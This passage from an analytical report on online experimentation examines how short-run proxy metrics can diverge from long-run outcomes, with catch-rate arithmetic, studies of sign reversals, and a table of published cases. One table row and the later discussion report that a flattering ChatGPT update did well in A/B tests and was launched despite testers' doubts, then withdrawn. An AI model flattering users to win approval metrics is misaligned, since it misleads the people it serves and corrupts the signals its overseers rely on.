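In this model, the company could have predicted the loss by analysing the two segments separately. In the first month, 11.1% of users leave in the well-served segment and 21.1% in the other. Dividing each segment's 5,000 monthly newcomers by its leaving rate gives the long-run numbers in the table. This works because, within each segment, the algorithm changes everyone's chance of leaving by the same proportion, which may not be true of real users.

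Ma offers no evidence of how often this happens on real platforms. The model applies to mature services that people freely join and leave, and the reversal occurs only if the poorly served segment's proportional improvement is more than nine times the other segment's proportional loss. A long experiment that also assigned newcomers to the two algorithms could detect the reversal, but in this example a quarterly holdout would end four months too early.

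## How often the checks caught divergence before harm

Published cases show that platforms sometimes catch a misleading metric in time, but not how often. For that, outsiders would need a catch rate:

catch rate = harmful changes stopped before general release / all harmful changes that looked good in a short test

No platform publishes the share of harmful changes that its checks caught in time, and probably none could, because the total would have to include harmful changes that nobody noticed. Airbnb's reviewers stop about five experiments a month. If all five are harmful, the catch rate is 50% if five other harmful experiments get through, and 5% if 95 do. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* reports that its teams run over 10,000 experiments a year and roll back 42%, or at least 4,200, but the company gives no count of the harmful changes it launched.

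### How a company could measure what it misses

A company could estimate how many of its launches are harmful by choosing launched changes at random and withholding each from a small group of users for a year. If 1% of launches were harmful, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful ones only about 5% of the time. Finding no harm in 300 launches would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1%, provided each comparison was large enough to detect harm.

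A company could also make its product slightly worse on purpose, as Bing did with a weaker ranking algorithm, and see whether its usual checks detect the change. This would measure the catch rate only for the kinds of harm the company thought of.

The closest published work evaluates metrics rather than decisions. *Measuring Metrics* compared Bing's metrics with experts' verdicts on past experiments. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score an existing proxy's reliability and find the user groups for which it fails. Neither paper counts how many harmful changes a company launched.

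A change can harm the people in a test even if it is never released to everyone. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some Bing users a very bad experience. Three months after the experiment, the affected groups had not fully returned to their earlier behaviour.

### Evidence that sign reversals are rare

Most participants at the 2026 workshop thought that sign reversals are rare and that the public literature exaggerates them, because a reversal makes a more interesting story than an effect that stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues support this with results from several companies.

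In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that they "could not find a single experiment" in which novelty or primacy effects changed a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. Significant effects more often grew over time. But Kohavi and colleagues don't say how many experiments they checked, and they advise teams to drop changes that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. A company that follows this advice will rarely find out whether an early loss would have become a gain.

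The finding also compares the same metric at two points in time, so it would not include the Bing ranking bug, which was a case of proxy divergence even if queries never fell.

For Google, Sigerson and colleagues cite evidence that short-run effects usually point in the right direction. The paper they cite is by Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*. It evaluates five proxies on 307 tests with this score:

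proxy score = (agreements − conflicts) / tests with a significant long-term effect

In an agreement, the proxy and the long-term metric both move significantly in the same direction, and in a conflict they move in opposite directions. The scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. A score of 0.10 could mean 10 agreements and no conflicts in every 100 tests, or 30 agreements and 20 conflicts, so the scores alone don't show how often a proxy conflicted with the long-term metric.

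In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) built a proxy for daily active users from 300 tests of a large recommendation system. They found no conflicts between the two metrics in more than 500 later tests. They had seen conflicts in other analyses, but in less than 1% of experiments.

This is the strongest public evidence that reversals are rare, but "none in 500" sounds more precise than it is. A conflict can appear only when both metrics move significantly, and the paper doesn't report how many tests met that condition. If the long-term metric moved significantly in 50 of the 500 tests, the proxy's 72% detection rate would leave 36 in which a conflict was possible. Finding none in 36 would still be compatible with a true conflict rate of about 8% among tests where both metrics move significantly.

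### How the choice of proxy changes the count

Researchers at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, found a similar result for some metrics and the opposite for others (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024, *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*). Daily active users, time spent, and the number of days on which each user engaged positively with something never significantly contradicted the company's north-star metric in past experiments.

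Other metrics did much worse. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) used 153 tests from ShareChat and Moj, another short-video app, and found that ratios, such as likes per video played, typically produced significant sign errors. If a change raises plays by 10% and likes by 5%, likes per play fall by about 4.5% even though both totals have improved. Raw totals were unreliable too, because a few very active people produce most of the likes and plays. Counting the days on which each person watched a minimum number of videos worked better.

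Reversals are rare partly because companies have already selected metrics that agree with their goals. A team that picks a proxy mainly for its sensitivity can expect more errors. When Jeunen and Ustimenko combined metrics to maximize average sensitivity, the combined metric sometimes contradicted the north star metric.

Their count may also leave out some of the most important cases. They looked for sign errors only among the 58 tests with a clear verdict, and they treated the rare tests where the north star rose at the expense of an important guardrail as ambiguous. A proxy that rose along with the north star in those tests therefore could not count as wrong.

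### What "long run" means in these studies

In the 300 tests behind Google's proxy, the long-term result was the average over the last seven days of a 30-day experiment. Hartog and colleagues measure it at day 55 at DoorDash, and Zhang and colleagues measure it over the first 63 days at Netflix. By day 63, the effects of Pandora's extra advertisements were still far from their final size, and the benefit of Facebook's quality terms may not yet have appeared. These studies provide good evidence about reversals within a month or two, but little about slower ones.

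Statistical noise can make the count of reversals too low or too high. If a test has a 50% chance of detecting an early gain and an independent 50% chance of detecting the later loss, only a quarter of true reversals will be significant at both points. But among 10,000 changes with no effect, about 12 would falsely appear to reverse, with a significantly good result in one period and a significantly bad one in the other, if the two periods were independent. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that long tests can also create false trends because cookies are lost and the mix of remaining users changes.

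Sigerson and colleagues agreed that reversals are rare, but they acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also have an interest in the methods that depend on reversals being rare. Of the paper's 25 authors, 15 gave a technology company as their affiliation, and some of the others used to work for one. Their agreement deserves weight because they have seen far more experiments than any outsider, but nobody outside their companies can check it against the companies' records.

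### Where reversals are more likely

The workshop participants expected exceptions mainly in content quality and relevance, in pricing, and in games where aggressive charging brings in money at first but drives players away.

Pricing tests can mislead when some customers book further ahead than others. Airbnb found that the short-run and long-run effects can then have opposite signs. Suppose hosts have 80 nights to sell for dates several months away. At $100 a night, guests book 10 during a two-week test and 70 later, for a total of $8,000. A new pricing rule charges $80 for early bookings. Guests now book 20 nights during the test, leaving only 60 to sell later at $100. Revenue during the test rises by 60%, from $1,000 to $1,600, but total revenue falls by 5%, to $7,600. Airbnb's pricing tests typically last about four months.

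These exceptions include some of the most common work on a platform, since teams that run a feed or search engine constantly change quality and relevance signals. If 10% of a company's tests fall into these categories and account for all of its reversals, an overall reversal rate of 1% means a rate of 10% in those tests.

### What a 1% rate would mean

Take an illustrative platform that runs 10,000 tests a year, launches a quarter of the changes, and later sees 1% of those launches reverse:

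10,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 25 harmful changes a year

Each of the 25 would have passed its test and probably been counted among its team's successes. The 10,000 tests are at the low end of the workshop's range for large platforms, but the launch rate and the 1% reversal rate are assumptions. At Spotify, only about 12% of tests end in a launched improvement, which would reduce the total to 12. A reversal rate of 0.1% would reduce the original 25 to two or three.

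If each of the 25 changes eventually lowers retention by 0.1%, together they lower it by about 2.5%. A holdout covering all of the year's launches might not reveal this, because the other 2,475 launches would cancel the loss if they raised retention by an average of 0.001% each.

Long tests of individual changes would probably miss most of them too. If the company chose 50 of the 2,500 launches at random for a year-long comparison, the sample would have a 60% chance of including none of the 25. Choosing changes to quality signals and prices more often would improve the odds if the workshop participants are right about where reversals occur.

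The calculation covers only losses that eventually appear in the north-star metric. A change that makes an app harder to stop using may raise retention permanently, so it would not be among the 25.

### The published cases

The table lists the main cases so far in which an early or narrow metric pointed the wrong way, missed a problem or badly misjudged an effect. It also includes one new case. In 2012, YouTube began ranking videos by watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

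| Case | What gave the warning | When it came | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing: a bug raised queries and revenue | Analysis of the suspicious gains | During a test | Made sessions per user a key part of its OEC |
| MSN: a new Mail button raised clicks | Daily trend in clicks | During a test | Ended the test early |
| Airbnb: hiding house rules raised bookings | Counter-metric (review ratings) | During a test | Not reported |
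| Facebook: using fewer quality terms raised activity | Two-year holdout | Before any general removal | Not reported |
| ChatGPT: a flattering update did well in A/B tests | Expert testers, then users | Before release, then during it | Launched the update, then withdrew it |
| Google: number of search advertisements | Tests of about three months | After release | Cut advertisements on mobile search by about half |
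| YouTube: ranking by clicks | Not reported | After release | Added watch time to the goal |
| Facebook: promoting political posts by predicted comments and shares | Surveys and internal analyses of popular posts | After release | Stopped in 2021 |
| Instagram: optional safety tools that few teenagers used | Adoption figures | After release | Declined to turn on Quiet Mode by default, then did so in 2024 |
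| Facebook: fewer notifications reduced time spent at first | Test of over a year | Unclear | Kept sending fewer |
| YouTube: demoting tabloid-style videos reduced watch time at first | Three-month comparison | Unclear | Still used labels for such videos in 2021 |
| Pandora: more advertisements slowly reduced listening | 21-month test | Unclear | Not reported |
| Pinterest: the early gain from badges shrank by almost two-thirds | Test of over a year | Unclear | Not reported |

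In four of the 13 cases, the warning clearly came before general release and the company is not known to have ignored it. In the ChatGPT case, a warning came in time but OpenAI launched the update anyway. Four warnings came after release, and the timing of the other four is unclear. These cases are not a random sample, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how often the checks catch divergence before harm.

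Only one of the warnings came from a guardrail metric, at Airbnb. This probably understates how useful guardrails are, because a team that stops a slow or faulty feature within a few days has little reason to write about it. Six warnings came from long tests and holdouts, partly because these cost so much that companies and researchers tend to publish the results. None came from a surrogate index.

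### Missing metrics, late warnings and overruled warnings

A check can fail because the company has no metric for the harm, because the warning arrives too late, or because someone with authority overrules it. The chance of stopping a harmful change depends on all three:

chance of stopping it = chance that a metric covers the harm × chance that it gives a warning in time × chance that the company acts on the warning

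Suppose a company's checks flag 80% of harmful changes, 50% of those warnings arrive in time, and the company acts on 90% of the timely warnings. It then stops 36% of harmful changes. Acting on every timely warning would raise that only to 40%, whereas getting 75% of the warnings in time would raise it to 54%. A company that measures only how often it acts on warnings would think its checks were working well.

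Neither Bing's goals nor OpenAI's launch tests included a metric for the harm, and each company decided what to measure only after something had gone wrong.

Facebook had a metric for the loss from using fewer quality terms, but the loss appeared too late for an ordinary test to detect.

Better measurement helps little when managers already have a warning and don't act on it. OpenAI launched its update despite its testers' doubts. According to trial testimony, Meta's leadership did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default. New York alleges that TikTok went ahead with its placebo test despite a product manager's objection.

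Reviewers are sometimes right to overrule a warning. Airbnb's reviewers launch about 80% of the experiments that its system flags, and many of those flags may be false alarms. Airbnb could check by keeping a small holdout for each of these launches. There are about 20 a month, so this would require about 240 comparisons a year, far fewer than following every launch. If most of these changes turned out to be harmful, the reviewers would know that they were too lenient.

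### Who publishes the record

Nine of the 13 cases come mainly from technical papers, company blogs and books. In most of these, a team spotted a problem or learned something useful, and none involves serious harm to a person. Publishing such stories helps companies recruit researchers and, in Spotify's case, sell an experimentation platform. A company's lawyers would be much less likely to approve a paper about a harmful change that stayed in place for three years.

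The other four cases, including both overruled warnings in the table, are known at least partly through leaks, court testimony or investigative reporting. Facebook's holdout, for example, became public through an internal document and a journalist's book. These sources reveal failures that companies would not have published, but they over-represent large American companies, harm to children, and disputes that left a written trail. A smaller company with no lawsuits or leaks may have the same problems without appearing in the record.

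These biases skew the evidence in different directions. Companies' accounts make the checks look more effective than they are, while lawsuits concentrate on the worst failures. Researchers write up striking reversals and leave out thousands of stable effects, and no source includes losses that nobody measured. A random sample of launches would fix this in a way that more published cases would not, but a company would have to choose the launches before knowing how they turned out and commit to publishing the results.
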